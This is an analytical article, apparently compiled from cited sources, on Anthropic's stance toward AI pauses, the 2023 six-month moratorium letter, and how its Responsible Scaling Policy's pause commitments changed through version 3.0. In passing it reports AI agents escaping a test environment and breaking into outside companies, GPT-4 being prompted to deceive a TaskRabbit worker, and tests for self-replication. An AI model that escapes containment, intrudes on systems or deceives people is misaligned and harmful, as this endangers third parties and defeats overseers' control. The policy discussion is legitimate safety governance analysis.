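# Anthropic's public positions on AI pauses, moratoria and calls to prohibit superintelligence

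## What a halt to AI development can mean, and who speaks for Anthropic

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. It was founded in 2021 by former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One founder, chief executive Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The founders believed that people who worry about the dangers of AI should be building the most advanced systems themselves. In November 2026, the company raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, the largest on record, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

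Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and some AI workers have asked Anthropic and its competitors to stop making AI more capable. The requests differ in how long the halt would last, from six months to no end date, and in who would stop, from one company going first to every developer in the world stopping together. A company can refuse one of these requests and accept another without contradicting itself, so each of Anthropic's answers makes sense only alongside the request that prompted it.

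### Why a worried company builds AI

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explained why it builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, and that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human ability. Some safety techniques also work only on large models. In one of these, Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers against written principles. Anthropic concluded that safety research needs an institution that has large models and puts safety first. It conceded that research motivated by safety could hasten the release of dangerous systems.

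In the same document, Anthropic wrote that if making advanced AI safe proves nearly impossible, it could put its efforts into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime." It also warned that the signs of this might be sudden and hard to spot, which leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever interprets them.

Anthropic's theory of how safety work at one company can influence the others is the "race to the top," which Amodei described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented recruits, which gives companies that lose those recruits a reason to copy the practices. Published analyses of risk help the public supervise the whole industry. Amodei's evidence is mostly about hiring. When recruits join because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they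 turned down, and reports that after a few such messages the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

Amodei says a company has more influence on its rivals when it is in the lead, though it keeps some when it is behind. He admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Under this theory, a company that halts alone gives up some of its influence over the companies that continue.

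Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but doubts that it outweighs the harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Anthropic is running two races and drawing others into both, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. That is a bad trade if the best practices in the industry are still far from adequate. The hiring stories are some evidence that practices spread, but they don't show whether those practices are good enough.

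### What there is to stop

Building a frontier model involves several activities, and a company can halt one while the rest continue.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers run an enormous amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers, and a program keeps changing the numbers to make the network better at predicting what comes next. This takes large data centers and a lot of time. Progress is usually tracked by loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model improves. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing well at tasks. Kaplan explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that in this stage a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Pretraining loss does not measure what the model learns in this stage, so a limit on loss alone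 would not restrict it.

Capability research runs alongside both stages. Anthropic uses the term for work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, such as finding more efficient ways to train them. This research needs people and computing power, and a company can cut back on either, but outsiders have trouble seeing whether it has. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed reporting how it divides its computing power and how much of its AI research is done by AI.

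A halt could also cover internal use. A company can put a finished model to work internally before releasing it to customers, and much of that work now goes into building the model's successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI to build more capable AI. In "full RSI", no human takes part.

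Public release is the last stage and the easiest for outsiders to observe. A developer that holds back a release still has the model and can use it. Anthropic, for example, trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

The company's recent measures apply to several of these stages. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, has paused model launches, and said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier-advancing model in research on improving later ones, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). People could call any of these a "pause" in conversation, but their effects may be very different.

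In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, roughly estimates the difference. In the group's model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, if research continues meanwhile. The 14-day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress. Lifland thinks the first figure is somewhat low, and the comparison is between a single delay and a rule that applies to each successive model. Still, the general point seems right, because researchers keep finding improvements while a training run waits, and the delayed run can use them.

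### Kinds of halt

Requests for a halt differ in who would stop, what they would stop, for how long, and on what condition. OpenAI is a recent example of a company stopping alone. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The table compares this case with other kinds of halt.

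| Kind of halt | Who stops, and what | How long, and on what condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Every developer stops a named activity, by agreement or by law | A fixed or minimum term | The 2023 open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Unilateral pause | One company stops training more capable models | As long as it chooses, whatever its rivals do | OpenAI's halt to its own training after the break-ins |
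| Conditional pledge | One company promises publicly to stop | The promise takes effect if the other leading developers also stop | A chief executive declares, "We will stop if the other leading laboratories do" |
| Coordinated, verifiable pause | Several developers in several countries stop | Until agreed terms lift it; each can check that the others are keeping to it | The arrangement that Anthropic sketched in June 2026 |
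| Prohibition | Everyone refrains from building a certain kind of AI | No end date; it lifts only when stated conditions hold | The 2025 call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Pacing | Developers slow the growth of capabilities while training and research go on | As long as safety work needs to keep up | A 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones |

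A company can make a conditional pledge quickly and on its own, and it doesn't have to act until its rivals do. A coordinated pause requires much more to be arranged first. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says that such a pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

Anthropic's current position depends on the distinction between pausing and pacing. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." It means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that they have. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, draws a similar distinction. A pause stops progress and then restarts it, possibly from a worse position, which Leicht considers a blunder. Pacing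 means choosing a speed and adjusting it as conditions change.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also complained that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and offered three versions. Input limits restrict the resources used for development, above all computing power. Safety gates block further development until a developer meets a safety standard. Speed limits cap progress in a given period. Leicht would combine all three in sequence.

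If no developer can meet a safety gate's standard, the gate stops development until one can, which is hard to distinguish from a pause. At the other extreme, a generous speed limit might change very little. "Pacing" covers this whole range, so someone who endorses it has not yet said how much slower AI development should go.

The AI Futures Project wants an actual pause, and its disagreement with Leicht is about what would happen during it. Lifland and colleagues would halt AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China. Leicht's objection is strongest against a pause that achieves nothing before it ends. Whether this one would achieve anything depends mainly on how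 the Chinese government responded, and Lifland and colleagues plan for the possibility that it would refuse.

The word "moratorium" can also mislead because the federal moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have halted state regulation of AI, not AI development. Amodei publicly opposed it.

### Whose words count as Anthropic's

Anthropic's statements do not all bind the company. Its formal policies carry the most weight. The main one here is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. Anthropic can rewrite this policy, but outsiders can hold the company to the text of the current version. Unsigned posts in the company's name, such as *Core views on AI safety*, come next. They record what Anthropic thought at the time and usually commit the company to less.

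Some posts on the company's site appear under one officer's name. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, wrote the December 2026 article on measuring capabilities largely in the first person, as a contribution to a discussion with OpenAI's chief scientist. The article is good evidence of what senior people at Anthropic are considering, but not that the company has adopted what it proposes.

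Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, a research arm, on March 11, 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. Clark, another co-founder, leads it. In the announcement, Anthropic said the Institute's findings will inform the company's actions, which falls short of letting the Institute decide them. Anthropic assigned subjects on which it already has "defined priorities and perspectives" to a separate Public Policy team. The examples it gave included export controls and model safety, but not a pause.

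Amodei's essays are harder to classify as personal or company statements. They appear on his personal website and are mostly his own opinion, but they also contain company decisions. The September essay states that Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access to its systems and staff. The November essay announced the training delay. A reader has to check each sentence to see whether it gives the chief executive's view ("I believe") or a company commitment ("Anthropic is committing"). Anthropic seems to observe this distinction, since its page on measuring the pace of development attributes the call for pacing to Amodei by name.

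Interviews are weaker evidence of commitment than any of these, although they can show how a leader reasons under questioning. Private remarks are weaker still. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the heading *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays the accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities, and that it later did so without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. If the accusation is true, those people have a real grievance. But an impression is very hard to enforce, which is one reason campaigners ask for public, written promises.

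More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier," which urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Their signatures did not commit their employers. *When AI builds itself* similarly describes the staff remarks it quotes as "not official company positions."

The reception of that June 2026 post shows how ignoring these differences can lead readers to misunderstand Anthropic's position. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. In *Fortune*, the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) added that the company "urges a global pause on development." The title of Internet Governance Project's critical response, *Anthropic Tries to Revive the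 AI Pause* (2026), gave much the same impression. Then in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Anyone who had read only the headlines would conclude that Anthropic had called for a global pause and changed its mind within six months.

The texts themselves are closer together. Favaro and Clark asked for the means to pause and said the necessary verification did not yet exist, which fits with Amodei's "infeasible." His "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with their statement that they "expect" Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Amodei's essay also makes an exception, in parentheses, that "we would stop" if the company no longer believed it could build AI safely. Neither statement specifies a date, a test or who would decide.

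## The 2023 call for a six-month moratorium

The first widely publicized request for a halt came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, called on all AI labs "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

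### What the letter asked for

The proposed pause covered only training runs that went beyond GPT-4. Labs could go on selling their existing models and doing most kinds of research, and the Future of Life Institute wanted them to put more research into making existing systems safe, interpretable and robust. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on March 31, 2023, said the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors." It mentioned Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as labs whose leaders had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation.

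The letter required the pause to include "all key actors" and be "public and verifiable," but didn't explain how anyone would verify it. In its FAQ, the Institute said most researchers agreed that the total computation used in a training run was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It didn't give a number. The obvious candidate was the amount used to train GPT-4, but Clark (2023) noted in *Import AI 321*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that OpenAI had not disclosed it, so nobody outside the company knew exactly where that threshold would fall. Regulators could have chosen a round number instead, but a lab could not show that it was complying until someone set the threshold.

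The Institute wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking that labs followed them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system that met them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make AI companies liable for harm and fund safety research. The Institute conceded in its FAQ that this governance work "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months." The letter set no test for ending the pause, and labs probably couldn't have met the safety standard by the autumn if they had used it as the test.

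If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium." This fallback answers the most common objection to stopping, that a company that stops alone will fall behind, because a law would bind its rivals too. The Institute gave no evidence for its belief that the leading labs "themselves would like a pause" and that competition was holding them back. Anthropic could have supplied some by endorsing a government moratorium, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

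### What Anthropic said that year

Anthropic appears to have published no statement for or against the letter. Press accounts of the signatories focus on Musk, Wozniak and Bengio and don't mention any of Anthropic's leaders. Among its competitors, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company had already spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety and alignment.

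The best guide to Anthropic's thinking that month is *Core views on AI safety*. Much of it concerns the same problem as the letter, although the company published it on March 8, two weeks before the letter's date. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer AI progress to slow enough for the transition to take "centuries rather than years or decades," but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected, even if it hoped for others. It took some care not to speed up progress, for example by generally not publishing research that makes models more capable. But it treated the overall pace as a given, and the document contains no proposal for getting other developers to slow down.

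Anthropic addressed when to stop by describing a range of scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic wrote that "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems." Its job would then be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

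Anthropic also wrote that, without sufficient evidence to the contrary, it should always assume that it might be in a pessimistic world. Supporters of a pause can cite that sentence in their favor, because nobody had such evidence in March 2023. Anthropic instead concluded that it should do more research into telling the possible worlds apart. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only "if safety standards can be met." This plan led to the Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Anthropic wanted to write the standard while it continued development and stop if it failed to meet it, whereas the Institute wanted everyone to stop before working out a standard.

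Clark's newsletter, a more informal record, did not mention the letter in its April 3 issue, the first after the letter reached the press. In that issue, *Import AI 323*, Clark (2023) did take the underlying worry seriously. He defended a paper by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition would favor selfish AI systems over humans, and headed his comments "the scientists are trying to warn us." Two weeks later, the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay on slowing the race to "God-like AI." In *Import AI 325*, Clark (2023) found it notable that so many people who stood to profit from AI were saying "we should slam on the brakes," but he did not say whether he agreed with them.

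In May, Clark (2023) responded in *Import AI 329* to a related proposal from Bengio, to build AI systems that advise people and never act on their own. Clark called this "nice" but said the problem was enforcement. People already knew they could build agents, systems that do act on their own, and agents were likely to be useful for making money and winning wars. To stop people from building them, countries would have to coordinate in ways "far more involved than those we do today." Clark was writing about agents, not the letter, but his objection also applies to a moratorium on large training runs. Such runs should be easier to police, though, because they need so much hardware.

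Anthropic's leaders did sign a different statement, a single sentence published on May 30, 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. According to the statement, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman, whose signature Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. The statement doesn't call for a halt to any work, so a company could sign it without changing its plans. The signatures do show that disbelief in the danger was not why the labs' leaders had ignored the March letter.

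Amodei's clearest comment on a pause that year came in October, when he explained the new Responsible Scaling Policy on Logan Bartlett's podcast. He described two extreme positions: building and releasing everything as fast as possible, and stopping development, either indefinitely or "for some specified period of time." He said he had some sympathy with the second, but it "doesn't make much sense to me either." The Institute's six-month pause falls under the second position, so Amodei had rejected the idea by then, even if he never answered the letter itself.

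### Whether 2023 was too early

In September 2026, Amodei gave a fuller reason, writing that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He said the models of the day could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and said an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. On this argument, a month's delay has roughly the same drawbacks whenever it happens, but it allows more safety research when the models are worth studying.

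Anthropic had said about half of this in 2023. It already argued for building frontier models on the grounds that the worst problems might appear only when AI was near human level, and it said the models then available did not "pose an imminent concern." But it didn't offer either point as a reason to oppose a pause, and a reader could have accepted both and still signed the letter.

Much of *Core views on AI safety* also describes useful work on weak models. Anthropic planned to train traits such as deception into small models so that it could study these traits before they appeared in dangerous models. It said it understood the inner workings of neural networks significantly better than it had a year earlier. It listed dishonesty, sycophancy and "a stated desire for power" among the problems already seen in AI systems. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to bacteria. The Future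 of Life Institute's FAQ gave another example, which OpenAI had documented, of how a user could prompt GPT-4 into tricking a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into completing a test meant to keep bots out.

One prompted trick isn't much to learn from, and Amodei is very likely right that researchers can learn far more from the models of 2026. It seems safer to claim only that six months of alignment research in 2023 would have produced less than six months would now. That falls short of showing that a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense," especially as the letter would have left researchers free to study GPT-4 itself.

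The Institute also wanted the time for more than alignment research. A legislature can write a liability law or fund a regulator without having a deceptive model to study. Clark evidently thought that the models of 2023 already needed political attention. In the issue that covered GPT-4's release, he called the model "political power" and compared it to an oil refinery run by a single private company at the start of the oil age. He expected a political backlash, and was perplexed that governments were standing by while a few companies acquired such power. In his own essay, Amodei also calls more time for public deliberation "surely a good thing," which was as true in 2023 as it is now. His objection is strongest against the safety protocols, because it's difficult to write rules for failures that nobody has yet observed.

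The six months passed without a pause, as some of the letter's best-known supporters had expected. Max Tegmark, the Institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not thought the letter would stop companies from working on models beyond GPT-4, and said that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom." Musk "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause (Mollman, 2023), and he launched his own AI company a few months after signing (Gizmodo, *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development*).

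Governments moved faster than the labs did. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported in September 2023 that voters were repeatedly telling pollsters they were worried about AI. The White House had gathered voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish rules, and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI. Axios gave the letter some credit for making it normal to express deep fears about the technology. It is hard to judge how much credit the letter deserves, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also alarming people.

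These events count against both sides. Governments and the public had plenty to do in 2023, even with models that weak. But they did it while training continued, so they didn't strictly need a pause. A pause would have given them time for stronger measures before the next generation of models arrived. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, told Axios that the White House commitments were "not nearly up to the task," and put his hopes in the British summit and American legislation.

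The letter also drew criticism unrelated to timing. Reid Hoffman, who had a stake in the debate as a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what the models could do.

Some of the defenders' reply to the charge that the letter came too early was in the letter itself. The Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI's own view that "at some point" labs might need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The Institute responded, "That point is now." It assumed that very capable AI could arrive sooner than many people expected, in which case it made sense to start early on slow tasks such as regulation. In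 the FAQ, it cited biologists who stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments because of potential hazards and met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules before resuming. The Institute wrote that the biologists' work led to "huge progress in biotechnology." But the biologists did not have several companies racing to sell the results, so the precedent is less encouraging than it sounds.

Aguirre gave a more recent example to people who doubted that governments could slow AI at all. China already required companies to get approval before releasing chatbots to the public, which showed that a government could hold back a release. It didn't show whether a government could hold back a training run, which, unlike a release, need not be public.

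The defenders' best point may come from Amodei's own plan. The coordination he asked for in September 2026 requires government support and ways to check that other countries comply, neither of which was in place when he wrote. The Institute admitted that six months would not have been enough to build them, but negotiators could have started on both in 2023, because a treaty or an inspection system doesn't depend on how much researchers can learn about alignment from the models available.

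## Anthropic's own rule for when to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the rule it had planned in March 2023, took effect on September 19. A six-month pause starting on the date of the Future of Life Institute's letter would have ended three days later.

Anthropic's rule had no fixed term. It required the company to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, whether or not rivals also paused. Anthropic has since published eight more versions. The duty to pause lasted until February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced it with narrower promises that depend on what competitors do.

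### How the first version worked

Anthropic took the structure from the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was hardly more useful to an attacker than a search engine.

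A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic did not yet define ASL-4, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

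Each level required two kinds of safeguards. Containment measures dealt with the danger of merely having the model, which a thief could steal by copying its weights (the numbers that training produces). Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have measures that made theft unlikely to succeed for criminals and other non-state attackers, and impossible for governments without significant expense. Deployment measures dealt with the model's use by customers and staff. Anthropic could deploy an ASL-3 model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it, probably for dozens of hours per subject.

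Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with these requirements. Its definition of scaling included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so it couldn't get around a pause by training more efficiently. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Customers would keep the models they already had.

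For this to work, models had to fail the tests before they became dangerous. Anthropic said it would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute," a measure that treats better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough that a model would fail at a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. Suppose a model starts failing at 1 unit and becomes dangerous at 6. At worst, Anthropic would test it just before 1 unit, when it would still pass. The next test would come just before 4 units, and the model would fail. Its effective compute could then grow by another 50% before it became dangerous, and Anthropic could use that margin to finish its evaluations.

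Imagine that a successor to Claude 2 is partway through training and completes 55% of the self-replication tasks. That is over the 50% line. If Anthropic has already built the ASL-3 containment measures, it activates them and continues. If its security work is unfinished, it stops the run and investigates how dangerous the model is. What happens next depends on the findings:

- If the test was too cautious, Anthropic writes a new one. Its board approves the revised policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, and then training resumes.
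- If the model is close to being dangerous, training stays stopped until the missing security measures are in place. Anthropic must also have defined ASL-4 and designed tests for it.
- If the model is already past the danger line, staff lock down its weights immediately, and senior officers including the chief executive meet to decide whether to delete them.

Even after training resumes and finishes, the model can't be released until it passes the experts' testing. The pause lasts until the missing work is done. This is more specific than the Institute's letter, which set no criterion for ending its pause. But Anthropic's own staff would decide whether the safeguards were ready and whether the test had been too cautious.

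### The argument that this was the better pause

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in October 2023 that responsible scaling policies were "pauses done right." Hubinger welcomed campaigns for a pause because they built public support for regulation, but thought they lacked a coherent policy. Hubinger reasoned that people who want a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and advised them to campaign for companies to put that condition in their policies. Hubinger also argued that a company would accept such a policy more easily than an immediate halt, since it would give up possible future gains rather than its present business.

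Hubinger did not think voluntary policies were sufficient. In replies to readers, he said he had nothing against stronger measures and saw good scaling policies as an effective way to get a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was more attracted to a full halt. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) described a worldwide pause on work that makes AI more capable in general, including new algorithms and production of the chips most useful for large training runs. The pause would end when developers clearly knew how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and start again before the risk became more than negligible. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or taking small steps between pauses. But governments were not close to agreeing to this, and he considered scaling policies a good compromise with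 people who were less worried. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Supporters of a pause objected that the company would be judging itself, and would still be under competitive pressure, first to avoid pausing and then to resume too early. Some of Hubinger's readers also disliked the presumption that every pause would be temporary, since it might turn out that nobody knows how to make the next generation of models safe. Others wanted companies to promise specific tests and say which scores would trigger which responses. They worried that the policies would lead policymakers to think companies were handling the problem better than they were.

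Anthropic had partly met the demand for specifics, since its self-replication test had a list of tasks and a pass mark. But Anthropic had also written the test, would run it, and could change it. An Anthropic employee who reported to the board was responsible for compliance.

Anthropic's first year under the policy gives some support to both sides. In October 2024 it admitted, in its dated notes on the policy, that it had not met every requirement (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and in one subject area Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin. It judged that none of these lapses had posed more than a minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, and the three-day delay is trivial.

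Anthropic then loosened the rules it had broken. The October 2024 version allowed six months between routine tests instead of three, and dropped the sixfold margin because the science wasn't good enough to predict what the margin should be. It also demoted the self-replication threshold to a "checkpoint," because Anthropic no longer thought those abilities were dangerous enough to require ASL-3 safeguards. Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic would have had to stop training the hypothetical model that scored 55% if security was not ready, whereas under the new version the same score would have led to more tests and faster preparation.

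Anthropic may well have been right about all of this, since it had little experience when it wrote the first thresholds. The same version also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. But three of the changes made a pause less likely, and nobody outside the company had to approve them.

Hubinger's hope that voluntary policies would be a first step toward regulation has held up better. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

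### The ways out

The first version had one explicit exception. In an "extreme emergency," Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions." Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, which AI could help defend against. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its reasons public as far as possible.

An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have met that description. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It said it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

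The next major version reversed this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a new clause said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would add little to a risk that already existed. If Anthropic did lower its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The clause remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite.

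The 2024 clause was much wider than the 2023 exception, because competitors with similar models and weaker safeguards are normal in the industry, while a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe is a remote possibility. So from October 2024, Anthropic's promise to pause already depended partly on its rivals, although anyone who read only the summary could easily miss this.

Every version also had a more general way out, because the board could amend the policy. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but didn't need its consent, and Anthropic had to publish any change by the time it took effect.

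### Whether the old rule ever stopped anything

Anthropic does not appear to have halted a training run under the rule. The best evidence is in version 3.0, where Anthropic described one developer pausing for safety while others continue and wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen."

The rule came close to mattering in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed ASL-3 safeguards to keep it from helping people make weapons, so it activated them as a precaution when it released the model. The safeguards were ready, so it did not need to pause. But Anthropic had made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet just eight days earlier, which was awkward timing. Under version 2.2, the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal the model. Anthropic argued that so few people could carry out such a theft that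 they hardly affected the risk.

Anthropic considers the policy a success as a "forcing function", and the Opus 4 release is a fair example. The threat of a pause gave Anthropic's teams a deadline for building defenses, and they met it. A rule can do a lot of good this way without being used, but the release didn't show whether Anthropic would have paused if the defenses had been late.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like." Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the threshold.

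### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections but stopped using safety levels to set requirements for future models, because it had found specific lists of controls too rigid. Under the general standard that replaced them, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that its systems won't cause a catastrophe.

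Anthropic then separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's own plans included ambitious security research, and logging all its critical development work so that AI could scan the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models. It recommended much more for the industry as a whole, including that a developer should be able to show that even a team backed by a leading government couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive couldn't get around the controls. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

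Anthropic no longer had an unconditional duty to pause, but it kept two promises to delay in an appendix on competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defined as ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- **If Anthropic is in the lead.** Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
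- **If competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument of its own. Anthropic will delay as needed until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

Under the second promise, Anthropic could have to wait even if it was behind. A common summary is that Anthropic will now delay only if it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is serious. That describes the first promise fairly well but leaves out the second.

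In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justified the dangers. If a report relied heavily on the argument that other companies' models were dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve it. Anthropic also promised outside review of reports that covered highly capable models and had significant redactions. The policy's first version didn't require this, so the change went some way toward answering critics who had complained that Anthropic judged itself. But the reviewers can only comment and have no power under the policy to stop a training run.

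### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument in the policy was that overall risk depends on every developer, so the least careful companies would set the pace if a careful one stopped. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made a similar argument to TIME in February 2026, saying that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models and that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

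Anthropic could have given the same reasons in 2023. It already had competitors then, and it wrote the footnote about other companies' models with them in mind. Since then, the dangerous capabilities had come closer and, in Anthropic's view, the rest of the industry and the government had not caught up. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it.

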